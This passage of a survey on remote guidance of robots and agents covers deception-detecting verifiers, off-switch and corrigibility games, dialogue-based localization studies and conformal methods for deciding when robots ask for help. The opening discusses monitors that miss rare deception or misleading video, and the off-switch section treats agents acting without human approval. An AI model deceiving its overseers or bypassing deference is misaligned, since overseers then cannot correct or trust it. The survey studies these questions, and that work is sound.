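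The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorems are, because nobody has shown that the real verifier meets the theorems' conditions. Li and colleagues report an error of 0.18c for their main verifier, well under the limit of 0.5c. But that figure is twice the higher of its average error rates, about 9 percent, while the theorem limits the error on every possible record. A verifier that always misjudged one rare kind of deception could have a low average error and still violate the condition.

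The method would also be harder to apply to robots than to text. In the shopping task, the record shows every use of a restricted tool. A robot's log contains the commands it received and its sensor readings, which may not show whether the hand is holding anything. If the only evidence is the misleading video, the monitor has no more information than the human rater. The method is most promising where the robot records the missing facts but people don't have time to read them.

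### When to wait for permission

A remote guide may also have to approve an action beforehand or stop it. Some driverless vehicles can reject a remote assistant's advice, which raises the question of when an agent should defer to someone who knows less than it does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the basic model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act straight away, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. The person knows whether the action is good, but the robot does not. If both want the same result and the person is rational, the robot should wait, because the person will allow good actions and stop bad ones.

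*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. In this version of the game, the person and the agent each receive their own observation and share a single payoff. The paper looks for the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff. It assumes that the person is rational, that there is only one decision, and that asking the person does not lower the payoff.

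In the main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an agent has obtained code to do it. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
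|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the person has to decide knowing only which operating system is in use. On the old system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person stops it. On the new system it is worth +2, so the person allows it. The overall average is 1. The agent can do better by asking only when it has code for the new system and running code for the old system without asking. The person makes the same choices as before, but old-system code now also runs on the old system, where it is worth +3, and the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. Part of the plan's value is that the person can infer from a request that the code is for the new system.

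The agent could also say which code it has. The person would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. This illustrates a general theorem that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always wait without losing anything. The same is true if the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. If instead the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait.

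Between these extremes, better communication can make an agent wait less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent is in one common situation or either of two rare ones. With no messages, its best plan is always to wait. With two messages, it can tell the person which rare situation it is in, and act alone in the common one. (With the payoffs they give, always waiting is just as good, but a slight change to one payoff breaks the tie.) With three, it can report every situation and go back to always waiting. Giving the person more information can also make the agent wait less. In a variant of the file example, a person who learns the exact version number gets a higher average payoff, and the agent asks less often.

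All of this depends on the agent and the person having the same goal. An agent trained to maximize J_obs may have a different goal, and then its extra knowledge is no reason to let it act alone. Garber and colleagues similarly warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about.

### What a request tells the person

A robot's request for guidance helps only if the person draws the right conclusion from it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows this with an imagined warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors reveal that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator on the floor can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. In Tong's units, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so the operator expects it to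 be worth 49. If she reads nothing into being asked, she will tell the robot to go ahead. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf probably comes down.

If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops it. A weaker signal can also be enough. Stopping is the better choice once the chance of a hazard is above 34 percent, and she starts at 30, so a request only has to be about 1.2 times as likely when there is a hazard as when there isn't. Tong also shows that over repeated rounds the operator can learn from outcomes and earlier requests, though the analysis is only partial.

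*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) responds to Garber and colleagues by making deference the agent's highest priority. The agent's other goals, in order, are to keep its off switch working, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Nayebi weights the goals so that no reward for the task can outweigh deferring, and proves that such an agent will always defer, whatever it and the person each know.

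Nayebi also proves that obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good result. He ensures that the person benefits on average by adding two conditions: the person stops the agent whenever stopping looks better on the information available, and stopping is not itself harmful on average. Stopping a car on a level crossing could violate the second condition.

Tong's operator could meet both and still approve the dangerous retrieval. If the robot always waits for permission, she learns nothing about the bracket from its waiting, and given what she knows, the retrieval still looks worth 49. The robot would have to tell her about the bracket, and Nayebi's rule on truthfulness doesn't by itself require this, because an agent can stay silent without saying anything false.

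## Experiments in which the guide must work out where the agent is

A guide has to place a lost robot on a map before giving it useful directions. In 2018 researchers began testing how well people can do this from conversation alone. In the three early studies below, one person guided while another moved or drove. Later studies gave both roles to AI models, and one from 2026 also paired models with people.

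### Pairs of people

For *Talk the Walk* (2018), de Vries, Shuster and colleagues photographed street corners in five New York neighbourhoods. One player, the tourist, moved from photograph to photograph. The other, the guide, had a map and knew the destination but not where the tourist was. The two could communicate only by typing. Each game used 16 positions, the four corners of four neighbouring intersections. The map showed only the kind of place on each corner, such as a bar or a bank, and left out street names so that the task would not be too easy.

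When the guide believed that the tourist had arrived, the software checked the tourist's location, and the game ended after three wrong tries. Pairs succeeded in 76.7 percent of the games they finished, whereas three random guesses would succeed about 19 percent of the time. De Vries and colleagues allowed the extra tries because people often ended up on the wrong corner of the right intersection, and these tries probably helped a good deal.

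The researchers knew what stood on every corner, so they could also calculate how often a guide who applied Bayes' rule without error would name the right corner. The figures below assume a tourist who walks at random, recognises every landmark and has a compass.

| Steps the tourist has taken | Guide hears what is on each corner | Guide also hears the direction of each step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
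| One | 52% | 73% |
| Two | 57% | 87% |
| Three | 56% | 92% |

The guide can seldom locate the agent from a description of one corner, because several corners may have a bar. Hearing about more corners helps, but much of the benefit comes from knowing how they are arranged. If the agent has passed a bar and a bank, knowing that the bank is one step north of the bar may rule out most of the places on the map that would otherwise fit. The guide can therefore narrow down the agent's location much further when the agent reports its movements as well as its surroundings.

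Real messages contained much less information than this. From a single message written by a human tourist, a trained guide model identified the right corner only 16 percent of the time, against 6 percent by chance. Giving it up to five messages raised this to just 20 percent. Accuracy was low partly because people described things that were not on the map. One tourist, at a corner marked on the map with a bar, wrote about "a field of some type". When a language model wrote the messages instead, with lines such as "at a bar", accuracy rose to 29 percent. Human guides evidently did better than the guide model, since they finished three quarters of their games. De Vries and colleagues suspect that they made up for their uncertainty by guiding well and choosing good routes.

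*The RobotSlang Benchmark* (Banerjee, Thomason and Corso, 2020) used a real robot car, fitted with a camera, in a 2.5 by 2 metre tabletop maze. A driver in one room watched the camera feed and controlled the car. A commander in another room had a still overhead image of the maze that did not show the car. The driver first described the surroundings so that the commander could locate the car, and the commander then directed it to three objects in turn. Sixteen students took part in 169 trials, and the researchers ranked the teams mainly by time.

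Commanders sometimes had to revise their first estimate of the car's location. In a sample of 34 conversations, more than a quarter contained a mistake and its repair, and in 15 percent the commander asked again where the car was. Players also made small checks as they went. For example, a commander might write "You should then have blue on your left", which the driver could compare with the camera view.

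To measure localization separately, Banerjee and colleagues asked eight people who had not played to read the opening of each conversation and mark where the car was. The marks were off by an average of 0.45 metres, measured along the maze's passages. That is nearly a fifth of the maze's longer side but less than two car lengths, which may be close enough for giving directions.

*Where Are You?* (Hahn, Krantz and colleagues, 2020) tested only localization, without a destination to reach. An observer started at a random point in a photorealistic scan of a real building. A locator with a detailed map of every floor exchanged messages with the observer until the locator decided where the observer was and clicked that position. Observers could walk around during the conversation, and the locator had to identify their final position. The researchers collected 6,134 conversations, averaging five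 messages and four minutes each, in 87 buildings.

In the buildings reserved for testing, locators clicked within 3 metres of the observer 70.4 percent of the time. An AI model given the finished conversations did so 32.7 percent of the time. The real gap is wider, because the model was given the correct floor and the locators had to choose it themselves. Much of the model's score also had little to do with the conversation, since a version given only the map scored 22.3 percent and always clicking the centre of the correct floor scored 22.6 percent.

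Three different pairs worked from each starting point. One or two pairs failed at 55 percent of the starting points, but all three failed at only 4 percent. Few places were therefore impossible to identify, and success depended heavily on what the players said and where the observer walked. Errors were larger in big buildings and in those with rooms that looked alike. The average error was highest in a cathedral with rows of identical pews.

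Observers moved in 63 percent of the conversations. The average error was 2.7 metres when they moved and 4.0 metres when they stayed put. Observers chose whether to move, so some of the difference may be because more careful pairs were more likely to do so. However, observers tended to move when they started somewhere featureless, such as a long corridor, so those who moved probably had harder starting points.

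### Questions for a guide who does not know the location

In *DialNav*, the agent starts with only a vague clue about the goal room, and the guide must locate the agent again each time it asks for help. Before building any models, Han and colleagues collected 2,231 conversations between people for the RAIN dataset, using the same collection of scanned buildings as *Where Are You?*.

The guide could look around the house on screen and select the position where they believed the other player was. The software then displayed the shortest route from that position to the goal, and the guide described it in words. A guide who selected the wrong bedroom would therefore describe a correct route from that bedroom rather than from the player's actual position.

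People ask different questions when the guide doesn't know where they are. In CVDN, an earlier dataset, the guide always knew the player's location, so a player could ask, "Should I exit this room?" A RAIN player in a similar position described a glass table on the left, a queen-size bed on the right and two doors open to a balcony. Han and colleagues read 100 of the RAIN conversations and found a description of the scene in 97 percent of first exchanges and 74 percent of later ones. Guides asked for clarification in 15 percent of first exchanges and 3 percent of later ones, so they usually gave directions based on the first description.

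Answers averaged 42 words and questions 28, and the average conversation had fewer than two exchanges. Han and colleagues explain that locating the other player takes effort, so guides preferred to describe as much of the route as possible at once. This saves time, but if the guide has the location wrong, the other player may follow a long set of directions before anyone notices. People walked an average of 47 metres where the shortest route was 31, though Han and colleagues attribute the largest detours to players who explored too much.

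These conversations do not provide a human success rate that can be compared with the results for AI models, because players could guess as many times as they liked that they had reached the goal room, and the researchers removed sessions longer than 22 minutes.

### From question to movement

Han and colleagues then used the conversations to train an AI agent and an AI guide. No people took part in the tests that followed. Each attempt ran through a loop:

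1. The agent decides whether to keep moving or to ask for help.
2. If it asks, a language model turns the panoramic view from its current position into a short description.
3. The guide's localization model scores every position in the house against that description and picks the best match.
4. Software finds the shortest route from the chosen position to the goal room, and a language model describes the route using the views along it.
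5. The agent adds the exchange to its instructions and moves on, until it asks again or decides that it has arrived.

To test how much the third step matters, Han and colleagues also ran the loop with a guide that received the agent's true location. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent stopped in the goal room. "Familiar" houses are ones the models had trained in, though the tasks were new.

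| | No dialogue | Guide estimates the location | Guide has the true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar houses | 18.2 | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| New houses, validation set | 15.4 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| New houses, test set | 12.7 | 11.9 | 17.3 |

Giving the guide the agent's true location helped in every row. In new houses, the agent did slightly worse when it talked to a guide that had to estimate its location than when it didn't talk at all. On the test set of 285 episodes, the success rate was 11.9 percent with this dialogue and 12.7 percent without it, a difference of about two episodes. That is too few to show that the dialogue did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Giving the guide the true location added about 15 successes.

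Even when the guide knew exactly where the agent was, more than four in five attempts on the test set failed, so better localization alone would have fixed only a small part of the problem. The guide could still describe the route poorly, and the agent could still fail to follow it.

The dialogue also changed how the agent searched. Without it, the agent passed through the goal room in 28.6 percent of test episodes but usually didn't stop there. With dialogue and an estimated location, it took about a third fewer steps and passed through the goal room in only 19.0 percent of episodes. Directions based on a wrong estimate of the agent's location may have cut short searches that would otherwise have reached the goal room by chance.

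### How one wrong location spreads

During the test-set runs, the guide's estimate was on average 22.9 metres from the agent. The same localization model had an average error of 15.3 metres in the test houses when given questions written by people, and choosing a position at random gave an average error of 21.5 metres. The comparison is rough because the agent was not in the same places as the human players, but the guide seems to have done no better than a random guess in these runs.

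The agent's descriptions are a likely cause of the guide's errors in locating it. In one bedroom, a human player mentioned a purple sofa, red blankets, two white pillows and several cactuses outside. From the same spot, the agent's language model described a hallway with a sink and a glass shelf. Han and colleagues tried replacing this model with LLaVA, a general model for images and text, which reported a large window with a view of a desert landscape. This was true, but a guide could not use it to tell one desert-facing room from another. In familiar houses, LLaVA's questions scored 9.0 out of 10 for fluency, against 4.7 for the original model's. The guide's average error in those houses still rose slightly, from 22.6 to 23.5 metres.

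Suppose the agent is in a bedroom on the second floor, but its description better matches a bedroom on the first floor. The guide picks the first-floor bedroom, and the software works out a correct route from there, out through the door on the right and up the stairs. The agent's room also has a door on the right with stairs outside, so the agent finds nothing wrong with the directions and climbs to the third floor. When it asks its next question, it describes a place farther from the goal than where it started.

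The 2025 models were unlikely to catch such a mistake. The guide's localization model used only the latest question, so it could not detect that the agent's apparent new location conflicted with the earlier directions. The agent also kept the old directions in its instructions alongside the new ones. A human guide could remember the first answer and ask how the agent got to the third floor.

A guide's answer can help even when the guide is wrong about where the agent is. In familiar houses, dialogue raised success from 18.2 to 27.0 percent even though the guide's estimates of the agent's location were off by more than 22 metres. This is probably because answers often describe the end of the route as well as the beginning, and an instruction like "Stop at the room with the white sofa" is useful wherever the agent starts.

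Misunderstandings also built up in *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles for pairs of AI models. In one puzzle, a copy of GPT-4o, by then an old model, had a map and gave directions to another copy that could not see it. The two copies succeeded in 55 of 100 conversations. When a pair did not establish common ground in the first few turns, later turns tended to make the misunderstanding worse.

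The guide can limit the damage by keeping several possible locations open. *DialogueVPR* (2026) points out that systems that return the best match for one fixed description cannot ask for more detail if the description is vague or the person misremembers. The localization model in *DiaLoc* (2024) revises its estimate after each exchange, so its uncertainty is visible throughout the dialogue. *LangLoc* (2026) asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a chair to the left of the table, and updates the probability of each position after every answer. This is close to the calculation with the white bed and the garden window. The method still relies on true answers, and an agent that wrongly reports a sink in a bedroom may also report a chair that is not there.

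### More conversations and a better locator

The 2025 models had fewer than 1,600 conversations to learn from. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds 238,028 generated ones, in a dataset called RAINbow. The researchers took short routes with human-written directions from older datasets and joined two to four of them end to end. At each join, an AI model's description of the view served as the agent's question, and the directions for the next stretch served as the guide's answer. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote this material as a conversation. The researchers inserted errors and detours in a tenth of the routes, including cases where the guide gives directions from the wrong place.

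When another AI model checked a sample of 100 generated conversations against the images, about 11 percent of the objects mentioned in the questions were not in view, compared with 2 percent in the answers. The guide uses the questions to locate the agent, so a model trained on this data may sometimes mislead its guide.

The second change was to the agent's training. Previously, the agent trained on separate segments of each journey and never on a conversation that developed as it moved. The new method has two parts. The agent first follows the recorded route and receives each answer at the place where it belongs. Then, from each of those places, it also moves on its own and makes mistakes, while the training software gives it the shortest route to the goal from wherever it is. This second part made no difference to the success rate in familiar houses, but in new houses it raised success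 from 21.2 to 29.1 percent, almost entirely through attempts in which the agent took a long detour and recovered.

Finally, the researchers built a new localization model from software that could already follow directions through buildings. They gave it the whole house instead of only the part an agent has explored, replaced the instruction with a question, and trained it to pick the position the question describes. The table shows the success rate as they added each part.

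| System | Familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, re-run | 30.8 | 14.5 |
| With the generated conversations | 34.1 | 18.3 |
| With the new training method | 38.5 | 15.8 |
| With both | 50.5 | 25.7 |
| With both and the new localization model | 58.2 | 29.1 |

The generated conversations and the training method achieved far more together than either did alone. The new localization model then added 7.7 points in familiar houses and 3.3 in new ones. The final rates correspond to 53 successes in 91 tasks and 70 in 241, so the figure for familiar houses in particular could easily be several points too high or too low.

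The older system's scores here differ from those in the 2025 paper, partly because the re-run used a different rule for when to ask. The gains in this table therefore have to be measured from its first row. All the table's figures come from validation houses, and there is no new test-set result to compare with the original system's 11.9 percent.

Han and colleagues also tested the new localization model outside the loop, on questions that people had written. It located the writer to within 3 metres for 49 percent of questions in familiar houses and 35 percent in new ones, where its average error was 11 metres. When they re-ran the older model, it managed 41 and 22 percent. The 2025 paper had reported 31 percent for the older model in new houses, so the improvement there may be smaller than the re-run suggests.

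People are still much better than models at working out where the observer is. On the *Where Are You?* conversations from new buildings, human locators picked the observer's exact viewpoint 56 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the new model.

Locating the agent correctly was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. In one attempt, the guide was wrong about where the agent was, but the agent used the information about the goal in the guide's answer to find its own way there. In another, the guide located the agent correctly and gave good directions, but the agent failed to follow them.

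### People working with the AI models

The follow-up also included trials in which a person took one role and an AI model took the other. Ten members of the researchers' own group each completed 20 to 30 episodes, typing messages through a simulator and working with both the older and the newer models. The published table lists results by "agent role", which means the role of the AI. The row for "Navigator" therefore describes a human guide directing an AI agent, and the row for "Guide" describes a person moving through the house with directions from an AI. These are the success rates in new houses, with the earlier result for two AI models added for comparison:

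| Who guides | Who moves | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | AI | 13.6 | 20.0 |
| AI | Person | 14.3 | 44.0 |
| AI | AI | 14.5 | 29.1 |

The paper does not report how many episodes each condition had. If participants divided them evenly among the two roles, two model versions and two kinds of house, each rate involving a person is based on about 25 to 38 episodes. The rise from 13.6 to 20.0 percent would then be about two extra successes, which could well be chance. The rise from 14.3 to 44.0 percent would be between seven and eleven extra successes, which is much stronger evidence that the newer AI guide was more useful. In familiar houses, people following the AI guide succeeded 47.8 percent of the time with the older version and 73.1 percent with the newer one.

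There was no sign in the trials that a human guide could make up for the AI agent's weaknesses in a new house, although people did well in *Where Are You?*. The newer agent succeeded 20.0 percent of the time with a human guide and 29.1 percent with an AI guide, though the tasks and sample sizes differed. The human guides had to work from descriptions the agent generated, and the agent could go wrong even with perfect directions. People who moved through the house themselves could describe it accurately and use common sense when a direction didn't fit what they saw.

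It is hard to tell which of these mattered most, because the researchers recorded only whether each attempt succeeded and how helpful the person found the AI, not where the human guides thought the agent was. Participants rated the newer agent's helpfulness at 2.2 out of 5 in new houses, barely above the older one's.

Most direct evidence on how accurately people can locate someone from a conversation therefore comes from people describing their surroundings to other people. A human guide who relies on an AI agent's descriptions may do considerably worse. But the agent in the 2026 trials was built from fairly small, specialised models, and a current general-purpose model might describe a room much better.

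### What simulated houses leave out

In a scanned house, nothing moves, so the guide's map is never out of date. The guide and the agent also see the same images, so if the agent correctly reports a blue cushion, the guide can find it in the same place. A person guiding a robot through a real building may have only a floor plan or a memory of how the rooms looked last month.

Movement is also simpler than for a physical robot. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints about two metres apart and always lands on one of them, so it never slips or gets stuck. When players in the RAIN sessions asked a question, their screen froze until the answer arrived, so the guide's information about their position could not go out of date in the meantime. A wrong turn wasted time but could not damage anything or hurt anyone.

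The real car in *RobotSlang* faced some of this, but its maze did not change during a trial, and a person drove it. Banerjee and colleagues also trained software to follow the commanders' directions, but tested it only in a simulated copy of the maze.

The simulated tasks are harder than they need to be because the guide receives only words, although the agent could send its full panoramic view. A guide with a picture of the bedroom would not have to depend on a language model to mention the purple sofa. For rooms that look identical, the agent could also send a record of its recent movements, which helped greatly in narrowing down the tourist's position in New York.

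## Experiments on when a robot asks for help

In the *DialNav* experiments, the guide hears from the agent only when the agent asks a question. An agent that has taken a wrong hallway but is confident of its route will not ask, so the guide gets no chance to correct it. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) likewise points out that a service robot can't ask for help with a failure it can't recognize. It proposes replanning through a simple button, which is useful only if someone is watching the robot.

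### Three triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed interval, where the agent asks for help after every five steps, for example, even when it has detected no problem. Some of these requests are unnecessary, but they can expose a mistake that the agent has not detected.

An agent that uses a confidence threshold gives each possible next move a probability and asks for help when the highest probability falls below a set limit. Other agents learn when to ask, using an extra part of the neural network trained on conversations between people to predict when a person would have asked.

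Han and colleagues compared three triggers for asking for help (fixed intervals, a threshold and a learned decision) by making the agent ask more or less often under each. With fixed intervals, the number of exchanges was only weakly related to success. With the other two triggers, success rose with the number of exchanges, but the gains levelled off after about three exchanges for the learned decision and four for the threshold. Han and colleagues suspect that the agent's separate modules made poor use of the conversation. The guide was also poor at locating the agent, so more answers from it may not have helped much.

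In the 2026 follow-up, Han and colleagues fixed the confidence threshold at 0.9, and their best system asked 4.7 questions per episode in familiar houses and 11.1 in new ones. Episodes were about 21 steps long in both, so the agent asked at roughly every fifth step in familiar houses and every second step in new ones. It asked far more often than people had in the same task, and the extra questions in new houses did not make up for the greater difficulty. Giving the guide a better localization model improved its answers and reduced the number of questions from 5.6 to 4.7 per episode in familiar houses and from 13.3 to 11.1 in new ones.

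Neural networks can be overconfident, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 may be right less than nine times in ten when it moves unaided. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, point out that the highest probability a navigation model gives is not a measured chance of being right. Someone who wants a particular error rate has to find the threshold that produces it.

### Choosing the threshold from past cases

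*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that relies on past cases whose right answers are known. The paper's language models are long out of date, but newer systems still build on KnowNo.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. KnowNo works as follows:

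1. Before the robot goes into service, researchers collect a *calibration set* of scenes and instructions like those it will meet, and label each with the right next action.
2. For each case, the language model proposes four actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five a probability.
3. The case's *score* is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
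4. The researchers sort the scores and pick one as the threshold, according to the error rate they will accept. This value is a *quantile* of the scores.
5. In a new scene, the software calculates 1 minus the probability of each option and keeps those at or below the threshold. These form the set of plausible actions.
6. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

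With 99 calibration scores and a 10 percent error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Its rank is the number of scores plus 1, multiplied by the target success rate and rounded up, which here gives 100 × 0.9 = 90. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains the reasoning. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the right action is in the set.

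Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.79. The robot then keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.21. In an example by Ren and colleagues with this cut-off, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl, 0.41 to microwaving the metal one, and less than 0.1 to each of two actions involving the waste bins. Only the two microwaving actions meet the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the model had assigned 0.8 to the plastic bowl and 0.1 to the metal one, the robot would have microwaved the plastic bowl without asking.

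This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but a worse model leads to more questions. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo would have asked for help in 86 percent of kitchen tasks, compared with 67 percent with Google's PaLM 2, at the same rate of correct plans.

The 90 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter internal target so that the promised rate would hold for 99 percent of possible calibration sets.

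For a task with several steps, they scored each calibration case by its worst step, so a single threshold covers the whole task. Calibrating each step separately would give a much weaker guarantee. If each of ten decisions had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all ten would be right only 35 percent of the time.

Two kinds of error remain. If the set contains several actions and all are wrong, the person can notice and stop the robot. If it contains a single wrong action, the robot carries it out without asking. KnowNo limits how often this happens, but the person still doesn't see the error.

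### Results on robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. All figures are percentages.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75 | 85 |
| Correct plans without help | 41 | 62 |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76 | 87 |
| Tasks completed with KnowNo | 74 | 76 |
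| Tasks in which the robot asked | 92 | 67 |

The plans met both targets, but the robots needed a lot of help. They needed even more with a simpler rule, which added the most likely options until their probabilities reached a set total. When the researchers tuned this rule to produce equally good plans, the robots asked for help in every sorting trial and in 81 percent of kitchen tasks.

In the kitchen, 87 percent of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76 percent of tasks, because it sometimes chose the right action and then failed to carry it out. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and it assumes that the text given to the language model lists the objects correctly. If the vision software had reported only one bowl, the planner would have had no reason to ask which one.

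### Newer methods

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the failures of execution. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and uses an AI model to select the outcome that fits the instruction or "none of the above". Conformal prediction again produces a set of plausible answers. If the set contains only one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the person to clarify the instruction. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks for someone to correct the movement. This distinction matters for a remote guide, who may be able to answer a question in a few words but have no controls to move the arm.

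The strongest recent results on meeting a set target come from Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They calibrated on failures of the whole task, including failures of execution. They trained a small add-on to predict how far the robot's next movement would be from an expert's. For each candidate threshold, they ran the robot on calibration tasks, let the expert act whenever the predicted gap exceeded the threshold, and counted the failures. They kept the thresholds with so few failures that luck was unlikely to explain the low count, then chose the one at which the robot asked for help least often.

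The experiments tested three robot models on four sets of simulated tasks. The success rate reached its target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, and fell about one percentage point short in the other. The robot asked for help at between 14 and 66 percent of decision points. With one of the models, help raised average success from 62.8 percent to 72.0 percent. Asking equally often but at random moments raised it only to 65.5 percent, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time.

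Robots that met their target success rate were not always reliable, because Liu and colleagues set the targets only somewhat above what each robot could do alone. On the longest tasks, the targets were 35 or 40 percent. One robot met its 40 percent target on these tasks by asking for help at two thirds of its decision points, but still failed more than half the time. The "expert" was a trained AI policy, so these results don't show how well the method would work with a person answering.

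### When new situations differ from the calibration set

The 90 percent guarantee assumes that the robot's new tasks resemble the old ones. Feliren and colleagues tested this with agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. They calibrated on whole routes, using the worst step of each. When the calibration routes and the new routes came from the same pool, the share of routes on which the set contained the right move at every step, averaged over 300 random splits, was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When the new routes were in buildings not used for calibration, that share fell below the target. The share of individual steps covered still met its target, but one uncovered step can send an agent the wrong way.

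Someone moving a robot to a new building would therefore need to collect new calibration cases there. Even in the same building, the guarantee can stop holding as the robot learns. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the robot stored the expert's corrections and consulted them later. This helped it succeed more often and ask for help less often, but it also changed the robot's behaviour, so the researchers recalculated the threshold on fresh tasks after each round of learning.

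### When the guide is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose a method would complete 90 percent of tasks with a perfect guide, any wrong answer makes the task fail, and the guide's mistakes are independent. The success rate then depends heavily on how many answers each task needs.

| Answers needed per task | Guide never wrong | Guide wrong in 5% of answers | Guide wrong in 20% of answers |
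|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 29% |
| 11 | 90% | 51% | 8% |

The *DialNav* agent asked about five questions in familiar houses and about eleven in new ones. The true loss for those numbers of questions would be smaller than the table suggests, because an agent can recover from bad directions. Clustered mistakes also do less damage than the table suggests, because several wrong answers in one task can ruin only that task.

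The same reasoning applies to the kitchen robot, which asked for help in 67 percent of tasks. Its rate of correct plans would fall from 87 percent to about 84 percent if 5 percent of the answers were wrong, and to about 75 percent if 20 percent were. Both rates are below the 85 percent target but above the robot's 62 percent without help.

A stricter threshold can make up for a few wrong answers, but it also makes the robot ask more often. If 20 percent of the guide's answers are wrong, a robot that asks one question in every task cannot exceed 80 percent success. To reach 90 percent, it would have to ask in no more than half of its tasks and make no mistakes of its own.

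Calibrating on whole-task failures, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem. Their calibration runs included the expert's answers, so failures the expert caused were already counted. If they calibrated with a real guide, the guarantee would allow for that guide's usual mistakes, but it would no longer hold if a less careful guide took over or the same one became tired.

How often a guide is wrong also depends on the question. Many of KnowNo's questions are about what the person wants, such as which bowl to heat, and the person can answer these without seeing the kitchen. A remote assistant deciding whether a school bus has its signals on has to rely on the camera view. Offering a list of options may also cause errors, for instance if people pick the best of several wrong actions when they should stop the robot. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes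 that researchers still don't understand well how people use such lists.

### Too many requests or too few

The guide's error rate also affects when a question is worth the delay. If an answer takes 30 seconds and a mistake wastes ten minutes, asking has to lower the chance of error by more than five percentage points to save time. The robot should therefore ask a guide who is wrong 5 percent of the time only when its own chance of error exceeds 10 percent, and a guide who is wrong 20 percent of the time only when that chance exceeds 25 percent.

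In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of people and robots planning tasks together, a robot that asked no questions succeeded in 71 percent of simple tasks and 40 percent of complex ones. It succeeded in all of them both when it asked about every uncertainty and when it asked selectively.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of deciding when a robot should alert its supervisor. Twenty participants each supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking its identifications of objects. They could guide the robot by placing points on a map. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts set by a fixed rule, and one with alerts set by a learned policy. The fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing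 new for 10 seconds. The learned policy was trained on earlier missions to trigger one when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to be useful.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
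| Reported workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants found the session without alerts the most demanding, because they had to keep watching for trouble while doing their other task. Even with the learned policy, more than a third of alerts did not lead to an intervention followed by progress. The improvements in area and workload are better established than the differences in alerts, which were only just statistically significant.

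These participants could watch the robot on a map and step in without an alert, so they could catch problems that the robot had not reported. They also supervised only one robot. Jiang and colleagues leave for future work the case of several robots competing for one operator's attention. Even if each machine asks for help at sensible times, the requests can overload the staff if many machines meet the same problem at once, as robotaxis did during a blackout.

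## Simulator and laboratory studies of remote operators

A remote guide responding to a request has to understand an unfamiliar scene and work over a delayed link. Both problems predate driverless cars. In the early 1960s, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people operate a remote mechanical hand with a delay of a second or more. The operators learned to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make the next. This *move-and-wait* strategy was accurate but slow. It also requires that nothing else move during the wait, which may be true on a workbench but not in traffic.

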